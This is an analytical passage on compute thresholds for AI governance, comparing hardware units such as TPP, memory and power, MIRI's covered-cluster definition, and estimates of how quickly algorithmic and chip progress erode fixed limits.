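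A fixed threshold would have been very disruptive for ordinary computers. By 2004 most new desktop machines were rated at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, so the 7,000-MTOPS level of 1996 would have required licences for many office computers. In 2006, however, the separate American controls on countries accused of supporting terrorism still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 processor from the 1980s, and so covered practically every new computer. A government can apply such a rule to a few embargoed countries, but it would find it far harder to apply one to its own businesses and universities.

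How long a fixed limit on AI hardware could last depends partly on how much governments are willing to spend enforcing it. In the 1990s, export officials stopped trying to control computers that manufacturers were selling by the thousand through many dealers. The best AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from a few factories, so governments have a better chance of tracking them from the start.

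## What should a limit on AI compute measure?

The best single unit for a limit on AI hardware is probably total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A limit in TPP allows the same amount of processing power even as chips get faster, and officials can add up the TPP of different chip models. But TPP understates the capability of chips that combine a slow processor with a lot of memory, so the rule also needs a limit on memory. It must also specify which of a chip's several speeds counts and which machines to add together.

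### Number of chips

A limit on the number of chips is the easiest to check, because an inspector only has to count them. But it treats NVIDIA's H20, a slowed-down chip made for China, the same as an H100, which is nearly seven times as fast at 16-bit precision. Each new generation also lets owners do more with the same number of chips.

Counting also requires a definition of an AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) borrows the American export criteria, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether the maker markets it for data centres. It warns that future AI work may not need specialised chips. For now, a narrow definition would exempt nearly everyone. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying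 Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

Gaming hardware is the difficult case. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and connected them for AI training, against NVIDIA's terms of service. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the same computing power as 33 H100s. If a limit of 16 H100s counted gaming hardware, it would therefore apply to anyone with 49 of these cards, which could include an animation studio or a large gaming café. But if the limit excluded gaming hardware, an owner could collect any amount of it.

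### Speed and TPP

A limit on speed avoids most of these problems because it measures what the chips can do, whatever their maker calls them. It relies on a theoretical maximum speed, as the MTOPS ratings of the 1990s did.

One H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Sixteen H100s together have a TPP of 253,184.

The same sum works for a mixed collection. NVIDIA's newer B300 runs at about 2,250 TFLOP/s, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. An owner with eight H100s and four B300s would have a total TPP of 126,592 + 144,000 = 270,592. That is about 7 per cent more than the total for 16 H100s, which neither group of chips would reach alone.

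Speed and TPP still cover some hardware that has little to do with AI, such as the fast chips in a climate research centre.

### Number formats

A chip calculates faster but less accurately when it uses fewer bits for each number. AI models tolerate the lost accuracy well, so manufacturers have added support for ever shorter number formats. NVIDIA introduced hardware support for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and for formats shorter than 8 bits in 2024, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

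The table uses NVIDIA's preliminary training speeds for one of its latest chips, the Rubin GPU.

| Number format | Speed | TPP | H100-equivalents by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4,000 TFLOP/s | 64,000 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit | 17,500 TFLOP/s | 140,000 | 8.8 |
| 4-bit | 35,000 TFLOP/s | 140,000 | 8.8 |

Suppose a law set the limit at 15,824 TFLOP/s, the 16-bit speed of 16 H100s, but did not specify the number format to use when measuring speed. An owner measuring at 16 bits could keep three Rubin chips, but an inspector measuring at 8 bits would find that a single chip exceeded the limit.

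TPP only partly corrects for differences in speed between number formats. An H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP is nearly the same in both formats. Rubin runs more than four times as fast at 8 bits, so its TPP more than doubles. A limit based only on 16-bit speed would understate Rubin's 8-bit TPP by more than half.

American export rules use the highest TPP that a chip reaches at any bit length. That also seems the safer choice for a limit on ownership, because a developer can switch to shorter numbers without buying anything. But it would be harder on scientists who need the precision of longer numbers, because it would count speed they can't use.

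A limit that counts operations in the wrong number format can be nearly useless. APP, the unit that the United States has used for supercomputer exports since 2006, counts only 64-bit operations. NVIDIA lists 296 TFLOP/s at 64 bits for an eight-chip B200 server but only 10 for the newer B300 server, because the newer chips lack most of the 64-bit hardware. Together, the B300 server's chips would score at most 9 weighted teraflops in APP, far below the current export threshold of 70, even though the server is at least as fast as the B200 server at AI work.

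Mixing number formats also distorts estimates of how quickly a limit will become outdated. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise a popular measure of GPU progress that compares older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4 bits. That measure gives a growth rate nearly double their own estimate.

Manufacturers also publish two speeds for the same format. The "sparse" speed applies when at least two of every four numbers in a block are zero, so the chip can skip them. The "dense" speed doesn't depend on skipping zeros. The sparse figure is often twice as high, but a limit should use the dense one because many programs can't take advantage of the zeros.

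Even the labels on published speeds can be unreliable. NVIDIA describes the 8-bit speed of its GB300 rack as "without sparsity", and the figure works out at 10,000 TFLOP/s per chip. But its specifications for a server with closely related chips imply a dense speed of only 4,500 TFLOP/s per chip. One of the labels is probably wrong, and a regulator that relied on it could misjudge a chip's speed by about a factor of two. A safer rule would require manufacturers to certify a dense speed for each format.

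### Memory

A chip's memory limits how large a model it can hold, and the speed at which it reads that memory often limits how fast a trained model answers. The 2023 export rules limited neither, so manufacturers could comply by reducing only a chip's calculating speed. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives NVIDIA's H20 about 15 per cent of the H100's calculating speed but 20 per cent more memory. AMD's MI308X has 18 per cent of the standard MI300X's calculating speed and the same amount of memory.

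As an alternative to separate limits, the same paper offers a composite rating that combines speed, memory size, memory bandwidth, link speed and energy efficiency. Relative to an H100, an H20 scores 0.75 and an MI308X scores 1.12, although the MI308X calculates at less than a quarter of the H100's speed. The rating may be a fair guide to what a chip is worth to customers who want to run models. But as a legal limit, it would invite argument over how to weight each factor, and it would count an efficient chip as more dangerous than an equally fast chip that used more electricity.

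A limit doesn't need that much precision. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same job in slightly more time, so no exact size is special. Separate limits on TPP and memory would be cruder but much easier to check.

### Links, power and price

Fast links allow many chips to work as one machine, and O'Gara and colleagues consider them a key requirement for training the most advanced models. But officials can't tell from link speed how many chips an owner has. A manufacturer can also slow the links and keep the same processor, as NVIDIA did with the A800. Link speed is more useful for deciding which machines to count together.

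Power use is an attractive measure because large sites already have electricity meters. It includes every kind of chip, even ones a regulator has never heard of, but it also includes cooling equipment and any other computing on the site. Ansari found no published study of how often officials relying on power use would mistake other work for AI training.

A power limit also favours efficient chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and an H20 about 400, so a limit of 11.2 kilowatts for the chips alone would allow 16 H100s or 28 H20s. Together, the H20s would be about a quarter as fast as the H100s. The limit would have to specify whether it covered the chips or the whole building. NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips, which is 2.5 kilowatts per chip including everything else the site powers.

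Price is the easiest unit for an owner to understand, and invoices would provide some evidence of what they paid. But the same chip can sell for very different prices during a shortage and three years later on the second-hand market. If the limit used market value, an owner could gain room for more hardware just because prices fell. A limit based on the original price would avoid this, but a buyer of used chips might not know what that price was. A limit based on what the buyer paid would allow fewer smuggled chips, since these usually sell at a premium, but people who buy smuggled chips are unlikely to submit invoices.

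### How quickly each unit goes out of date

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured trends in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025. The chips' 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory doubled about every 3.3 years. Release prices doubled about every five years and power consumption every 15 years.

The table uses these rates to compare limits that would all allow 16 chips today, assuming that the trends continue and that the owner buys the latest chips five years from now.

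| Unit of the limit | Chips allowed in five years | Combined 16-bit speed, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 16 | 11 times |
| Power of the chips | About 13 | 9 times |
| Release price | 8 | 6 times |
| Memory | About 6 | 4 times |
| 16-bit speed | 1 | No increase |

Only the limit on speed keeps the allowed computing power constant as chips improve, so it covers more and more owners. Within five years, two new chips would exceed it. The other limits cover fewer additional owners but allow each owner much more computing power. None of the units adjusts for better algorithms.

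### MIRI's covered chip cluster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, has made the most detailed attempt to combine these units. It drafted the international agreement that would put every "covered chip cluster" under monitoring. The definition adds up the computing capacity of any chips that could train or run AI, without separating AI chips from other fast processors. It sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which is meant to exempt hobbyists.

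MIRI rounds the H100's speed to 990 TFLOP/s, so the limit under the definition is 253,440 TPP instead of 253,184. The difference is only 0.1 per cent, but it would let an owner hold 107 H20s instead of 106, so a law would need to specify one figure.

The 2025 version of the definition measured only speed. According to its commentary, memory was important for training but mattered less than speed. On 9 April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a second trigger. A cluster now also falls under the definition if its accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes (16 × 80). The rest of the wording stayed the same. MIRI made the change to address training spread over several small clusters.

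The new trigger makes a large difference for some chips. The next table shows the most an owner could keep at one site without meeting the definition, calculated from 16-bit speeds and the unrounded limit.

| Chip | 2025 version (speed only) | 2026 version (speed or memory) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 |
| H20 | 106 | 13 |
| MI308X | 67 | 6 |
| B300 | 7 | 4 |
| Rubin | 3 | 3 |

The memory trigger corrects the worst weakness of TPP, its treatment of chips like the H20. It makes no difference for Rubin, because three Rubin chips already come close to the speed limit. If speed keeps growing faster than memory, the memory trigger will matter less for the best chips and will mainly cover unusual designs.

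MIRI's definition refers to "accelerator memory", but its explanation refers to "high-bandwidth memory", the expensive type used in data-centre chips. Gaming GPUs generally use a cheaper type, so they would count towards the second trigger under the definition but not under the explanation.

### One server and one rack

The DGX B300 is a standard NVIDIA server with eight B300 chips. The company's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, connects 72 Rubin chips. Wccftech's *nvidia vera rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists the rack's specifications. Both the server and the rack exceed MIRI's limit on every measure.

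| Measure | DGX B300 server | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, dense | 18,000 TFLOP/s | 288,000 TFLOP/s |
| TPP at 16 bits | 288,000 | 4,608,000 |
| Multiple of the limit | 1.1 | 18 |
| Highest TPP at any format | 432,000 | 10,080,000 |
| Multiple of the limit | 1.7 | 40 |
| Memory | 2,100 GB | 20,700 GB |
| Multiple of the limit | 1.6 | 16 |

A company that bought one ordinary AI server would therefore have to register it. The rack is far over the limit whichever format is used, but the choice of format could determine whether a slightly smaller server has to be registered.

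Memory also needs a fixed method of measurement. NVIDIA's product page lists 2.1 terabytes for the DGX B300, while its technical guide multiplies eight chips by 288 gigabytes and reports 2.3. For the GB300 rack, the company lists 20 terabytes of GPU memory but 37 terabytes of "fast memory", a broader total. If a limit didn't specify which figure counts, an owner's recorded holding could nearly double with no change in hardware.

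### When separate machines count together

Under MIRI's definition, chips count as one cluster if they are at the same site, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. The cluster rule in President Biden's executive order was narrower, because two linked data centres would have counted separately.

The same-site test is easy for an inspector to apply, but it can count chips from unrelated owners together. If 20 university research groups each kept one H100 in a shared machine room, the room would contain a covered cluster, even though no group owned more than one chip. The definition doesn't specify how close together the machines must be, which could matter on a large campus with several buildings.

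MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the connections in AI clusters but faster than nearly all internet connections outside data centres. The figure will need revision as ordinary connections improve. A rule should also specify whether it counts the connection in use or the fastest one the hardware supports. The B300 server has a networking bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, more than 500 times the limit. If only the connection in use counted, its owner could change their legal duties by plugging it into a slow office network.

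The joint-work test has no minimum link speed, so it covers machines that cooperate over a slow connection. It is the hardest test to apply because officials need to know what the machines are doing. It could also cover far more people than intended. For example, cryptocurrency miners have long pooled the work of separately owned computers. Under a literal reading of the definition, a pool of GPU miners could count as one large cluster, and it would be unclear who had to register it.

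None of the three tests depends on who owns the chips. A company with 16 H100s in each of ten cities would own 160, but they wouldn't form a covered cluster unless they were connected by fast links or used together. This would be a serious gap in a limit on ownership. It may be acceptable in an agreement about dangerous clusters, and MIRI's draft separately prohibits owners from splitting up a cluster to avoid the rules.

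An ownership limit should therefore add up all the computing power that one person or company controls, wherever it is. The total would have to include subsidiaries' hardware and hardware that others hold on the owner's behalf. Otherwise, a company could evade the limit by creating a new subsidiary for every 16 chips. American thresholds for precursor chemicals count each supplier's sales separately, but a limit on chips would need a shared register, because an owner can buy from several dealers and keep the hardware for years.

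## How quickly do better algorithms and chips weaken a fixed limit?

A fixed limit on computing speed could become largely ineffective within one to three years, mainly because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Most estimates of this saving fall between a factor of 2 and a factor of 20 a year. Faster chips weaken the limit considerably if it is set as a number of chips, but only slightly if it is set in FLOP/s. A limit that only makes training difficult also has no effect on models that people can already download.

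### Algorithms, chips and the number of chips

Better algorithms weaken a limit no matter what unit it is set in, because an owner can obey the limit and still train a better model every year on the same machines.

Better chips provide more speed per dollar and per watt. A limit on the number of chips therefore allows more computing power, and more people can afford to exceed a limit set in FLOP/s. A machine of a given speed also takes up less space and uses less electricity, which makes it harder for inspectors to find.

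The total number of chips is growing as well. Barnett points out that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, but that the number in smaller countries is rising rapidly. The number of chips the authorities can't trace matters most, and it can grow even if the share they can trace stays very high. If they could trace 99 per cent of a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents, the other 100,000 would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16. If the stock doubled and they could still trace 99 per cent, 200,000 would be untraced.

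### The time to a dangerous run

An owner who stays within a speed limit can still complete a very large training run by letting it go on for long enough. The time needed is

T = C / (S × u)

where C is the compute that the run needs in FLOP, S is the permitted speed in FLOP/s, and u is the share of that speed that the chips achieve in practice.

MIRI's draft agreement provides a convenient example. It leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored and caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, a figure that Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If the owner achieves half of that, then

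T = 10^24 / (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years.

Now let C fall by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run with the same result takes T₀ / g^t, where T₀ is the time it takes today. The wait until the run takes only T₁ is therefore

t = ln(T₀ / T₁) / ln g.

The table shows how long T takes to fall eightfold, from two years to three months, for several values of g. The other columns assume that regulators lower the limit every year to keep T at two years. They show when the limit would reach one H100, and then one high-end gaming card, which has about a third of an H100's speed.

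| g | Until the run takes three months | Until the limit is one H100 | Until the limit is one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years | 4 years | 5.6 years |
| 3 | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 11 months | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 50 | 6 months | 0.7 years | 1 year |

Barnett treats governing AI through compute as infeasible once a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model. The last column is only a rough guide to that date, because a GPU that is fast enough might still not have enough memory.

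The starting values matter less than they seem to. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent use, the same run takes five years instead of two. But the date when the run would take three months comes only 16 months later if g is 2, and less than five months later if g is 10.

The same is true of C, the compute a dangerous model would need, which nobody knows. If C were 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^24, the run would take 20 years today, and the fixed limit would last an extra 3.3 years at g = 2, one year at g = 10, or seven months at g = 50. A tenfold error in C is therefore less serious than it sounds, but an error in g affects every later date.

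If g is high, even the initial estimate of two years overstates the protection, because the owner can finish sooner by starting later. At g = 10, an owner who waited eight months and then started with better methods would finish about 13 months from now, instead of 24. At g = 2, waiting would save only about a month.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers estimate g by comparing models from different years. For each model they need the training compute, the release date and some measure of capability, but companies often keep the compute secret. A 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes two main methods.

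One way to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls is to plot the training compute of models that reached it against their release dates and fit a line. Usually only a handful of models are at the same level, so one unusual pair can distort the slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two models alone would imply a fivefold gain in a month, or more than 240 million-fold in a year.

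The alternative is to fit an equation for compute, time and performance to a large set of models. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so g was close to 3. But they assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker still estimated a factor of 3 in 2025.

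Tests also become useless once most models can pass them, which makes it hard to track progress for long. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. Their main estimate of g was 6, but two other ways of analysing the data gave 10 and 20.

Aaron Scher, who is listed first on MIRI's draft agreement, fitted trend lines to models at many capability levels and found a median factor of 16. After considering other evidence, he guessed 20. The draft agreement uses 3.

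| Estimate | Method | g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Mainly a fitted equation | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Fitted equation | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mainly a fitted equation | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines through models of similar capability | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's essay, 2026 | Judgement from the estimates above | 10 | 2 to 50 |

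The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are 95 per cent intervals and others are 80 per cent. The essay's author says the best guess of 10 might change from day to day.

Some simpler evidence supports the lower half of these ranges. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on a broad knowledge test, and from this Epoch AI estimates a g of 2 to 5. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also cites an estimate of about 3, from a study of falling prices for open models, and a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei.

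The published figures may be too low because most of them largely miss improvements in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. On some science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models improved results about as much as using roughly ten times more training compute would have, although they also cost more to run. The figures may also be too high, because developers may train their models to do well on popular tests, and the gain may not carry over to other work.

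For a safety limit, it is cautious to assume a high g. A government that planned for a g of 3 would expect the three-month mark after 23 months. If g were really 10, the mark would come after 11 months.

### Do small owners get the same gains?

A tenfold gain in efficiency every year looks implausible over a long period. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would use compute about a million times more efficiently. Their designs don't differ nearly enough to make a gain that large obvious. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and that some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones.

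Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the effect of scale by training small language models of different designs. They compared the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers estimated the gap at about 77 times for the training runs of 2017.

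Most other improvements from the period, such as better optimisers and activation functions, each cut compute by less than half. Their benefits also overlapped. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023, though the leading ones used more. At that scale they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might have been only 20-fold, or 1.3 times a year.

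Forethought, a research organisation, concludes that a fixed cap on training runs would last longer than MIRI's factor of 3 implies. Using an earlier version of the same study, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every 13 months for runs of 10^18 FLOP, compared with every seven months when runs grew at their historical pace. Nearly all of the gain at 10^18 FLOP came from the switch to Transformers, which has already happened.

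But a limit of 16 H100s permits far more than 10^18 FLOP. At the speed assumed above, those chips would perform 10^16 FLOP in less than a second and 10^18 in about a minute. A two-year run on them is larger than the 2023 runs for which Gundlach and colleagues estimated the 3,360-fold gain, so a small owner under this limit would be working at a scale where the large gains apply.

The stronger argument that a fixed limit would weaken slowly is that the owner's compute can't keep growing. Part of the past gains in algorithmic efficiency came from using the same algorithm in ever larger runs, where its advantage over the old one increased. Gundlach and colleagues show that if developers keep scaling up one type of Transformer, its efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. An owner who already uses current methods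 and can't buy more chips would benefit only from new inventions.

The size of this correction is disputed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the methods they used a few months or a year earlier. Compute doesn't grow enough in that time to distort the result much. In an example with invented numbers, a threefold yearly gain becomes 2.5-fold once Davidson holds compute constant. If companies measure progress this way, and their private figures are near the rumoured 10 times a year, g would remain high under a fixed limit.

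Gundlach and colleagues didn't experiment with training data, where the effect of scale may go the other way. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

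Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor data too. So small owners may miss some of the gains from better designs but get more from better data. Everything in the experiment was public, so anyone who stays below a limit could use it.

These studies make a g of about 2 plausible for small owners, but they don't rule out a much higher one. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters, while large commercial models have hundreds of billions or more. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, the first and longest stage, and used fairly easy tests.

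How quickly a limit weakens also depends on whom it covers. Gundlach and colleagues expect that restricting compute for everyone would slow the discovery of better algorithms, because some show their benefits only in large experiments. A universal cap would then weaken more slowly. But if licensed laboratories could keep adding compute, they would keep finding new methods, and owners below the limit could adopt any that leaked or were published. Forethought argues that larger experiments make a good algorithm easier to recognise, so rules against research would be less effective while compute was still growing.

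### The faster progress of 2026

Nearly all of these estimates use data from 2025 or earlier, and progress in pretraining may have sped up a great deal since then. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) published OpenAI's internal record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code.

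Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's loss figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models give to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

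That doesn't show that g has risen sevenfold, because a developer can reduce the loss with a larger training run as well as with a better algorithm, and the loss figures alone don't separate the two. As another explanation, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large amount of unused computing power within a few months, which would be hard to repeat.

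The measurement may also be imperfect. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can affect the score. The same blog points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so most of the progress between them must have come from post-training, which the loss doesn't capture.

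Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from success and failure at tasks.

Even a modest part of the acceleration would matter if it came from better algorithms. If g had been 3 and a year's progress now took six months, g would rise to 9. A run that takes two years today could then be done in three months about 11 months from now, rather than 23 months from now. Regulators won't know whether this has happened until developers publish the compute used to train each model and the model's loss.

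### Faster and cheaper chips

Hardware improves more slowly than algorithms and much more predictably. The trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured imply that speed per chip grows by about 62 per cent a year, speed per dollar by about 41 per cent and speed per watt by about 55 per cent.

The next table applies these rates to a cluster as fast as 16 H100s, starting in 2022, when the H100 came out. It assumes the original chips cost $25,000 each.

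| Years after the H100's release | Chips needed | Cost of the chips | Power of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | $400,000 | 11.2 kW |
| 2 | About 6 | $200,000 | 4.7 kW |
| 4 | 2 or 3 | $100,000 | 1.9 kW |
| 6 | 1 | $50,000 | 0.8 kW |

The trend fits the latest hardware reasonably well. On that trend, a chip four years newer than the H100 would be about seven times as fast, and NVIDIA's Rubin is four to nine times as fast, depending on the number format. The cost column is the least reliable because actual prices depend heavily on shortages.

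These improvements would quickly make a limit on the number of chips ineffective. Sixteen Rubins running at 8 bits and half their rated speed would perform 10^24 FLOP in 83 days. An owner could therefore cut the two-year run to less than three months by replacing the chips, even without better algorithms.

A limit on speed avoids most of this if it covers the number format that developers use. Under a limit measured at 16 bits, an owner who replaced 16 H100s with the three Rubins allowed and ran them at 8 bits would finish in about 14 months instead of 24.

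The choice of unit matters less when algorithms improve quickly. At g = 3, a limit on the number of chips reaches the three-month mark after 1.3 years, compared with 1.9 years for a limit on speed. At g = 50, the difference is less than a month.

Under a speed limit, hardware progress mainly increases the number of people who could break it. After six years, a single chip matches the whole cluster in the table and uses less electricity than a toaster. An inspector could no longer expect to find it from the power bill or the noise of the cooling.

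Falling prices also compound the gains from better algorithms. At g = 3, the hardware for a two-year run with the same result becomes about 4.2 times cheaper each year, so after two years about $22,000 worth of chips could replace a $400,000 cluster. At g = 10, the replacement would cost $2,000, about the price of a good gaming computer. An individual might soon be able to afford a violation that only a company could afford when the law passed.

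### Models that people already have

The formula assumes that the owner trains a model from scratch. Someone who downloads a finished model can skip nearly all of that work, and a limit designed to prevent training doesn't stop them. Barnett thinks even a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster too small for the authorities to monitor.

A cluster at MIRI's limit already has enough memory to hold the biggest openly available models. Storing each parameter in half as many bits would halve the memory these models need, usually with some loss of quality. A smaller model with 20 billion parameters needs only about 10 gigabytes to store them at 4 bits each, so they fit on an ordinary gaming card.

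Adapting a model is also cheap. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, would therefore take

6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

That is about 80,000 times less than 10^24 FLOP. One H100 at half its 16-bit speed would finish in less than seven hours. That much computing can be enough to teach a capable model a new task or remove some of its safeguards, but it wouldn't turn a weak model into a leading one.

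Post-training can improve a model far more than its cost suggests. Epoch AI reports that a single technique usually improved a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. Owners can apply such techniques to any model they can modify, so a model that seems harmless at release could later become more capable without anyone exceeding the limit.

Developers can also use large models to train small ones through distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate the larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's measured ability and needed only 3 per cent of its training compute. The 3 per cent leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, which already existed. A powerful public model can therefore reduce C for everyone who trains a smaller one.

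There may be a limit to how small a capable model can get. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, but predicts that no model below a certain size will be good at acting on its own across many tasks. Distilled models also tend to be more brittle than their test scores suggest. Nobody knows what that minimum size is, or whether a model that size would fit on a gaming card.

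To contain a dangerous model after its release, governments would have to check what people run even on small clusters. An ownership limit imposed after the release could still slow the training of the next model, and it would restrict how many copies of the released model each owner could run at once.

### Why chemical limits last longer

Limits on drug precursors don't weaken in this way, because each drug molecule needs at least one molecule of the chemical that forms its core. This sets a maximum yield per kilogram of precursor. A producer who gets half of that maximum today can at best double the output from the same amount.

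The American pharmacy limit of 9 grams in 30 days has therefore restricted each buyer to about the same amount of methamphetamine since 2006. A limit of 16 H100s, however, would allow owners to train more capable models every year. After five years of progress at g = 3, those 16 chips could train a model that would take nearly 3,900 H100s today.

The drug ceiling is set by weight, so a trafficker who switches to a more potent drug can get many more doses from each kilogram, as the spread of fentanyl has shown. But a different drug usually needs different precursors, which governments can add to their lists and customs officers can seize. Better algorithms run on chips that people already own, so they require no new material that governments could restrict in the same way.

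## Where have proposed limits been set, and on what reasoning?

Published proposals begin to regulate AI hardware at between 16 and about 1,000 H100-equivalents. MIRI proposes the lowest limit, mainly because it wants to stop much smaller training runs than the others do. It also explains its limit most fully, although it calls the number a guess.

### The limits in one unit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Three limit the speed of hardware, one limits only the size of training runs, and the other four focus on checking compliance without setting a numerical limit.

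*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the strictest of the three. It would require owners to keep every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. The aim is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can build it safely.

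*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it requires a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s and sets a prohibition at 10^19. A policy brief from ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded, applies the lower figure to cloud companies and data centres.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, proposes two higher thresholds in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human (2025). Chips in a fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep running, and no AI could run at more than 10^20 FLOP/s.

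The table converts these figures using the H100's 16-bit speed and adds the cluster rule from President Biden's revoked executive order. The costs are based on MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

| Source | Effect of the limit | FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | Cost in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitored facility | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | $0.5 million |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licence | 10^17 | 101 | $3 million |
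| Keep the Future Human | Remote permission | 10^18 | 1,011 | $32 million |
| *A Narrow Path* | Prohibition | 10^19 | 10,100 | $316 million |
| Keep the Future Human | Maximum speed for running an AI | 10^20 | 101,000 | $3.2 billion |
| Executive Order 14110 | Declaration | 10^20 | 101,000 | $3.2 billion |

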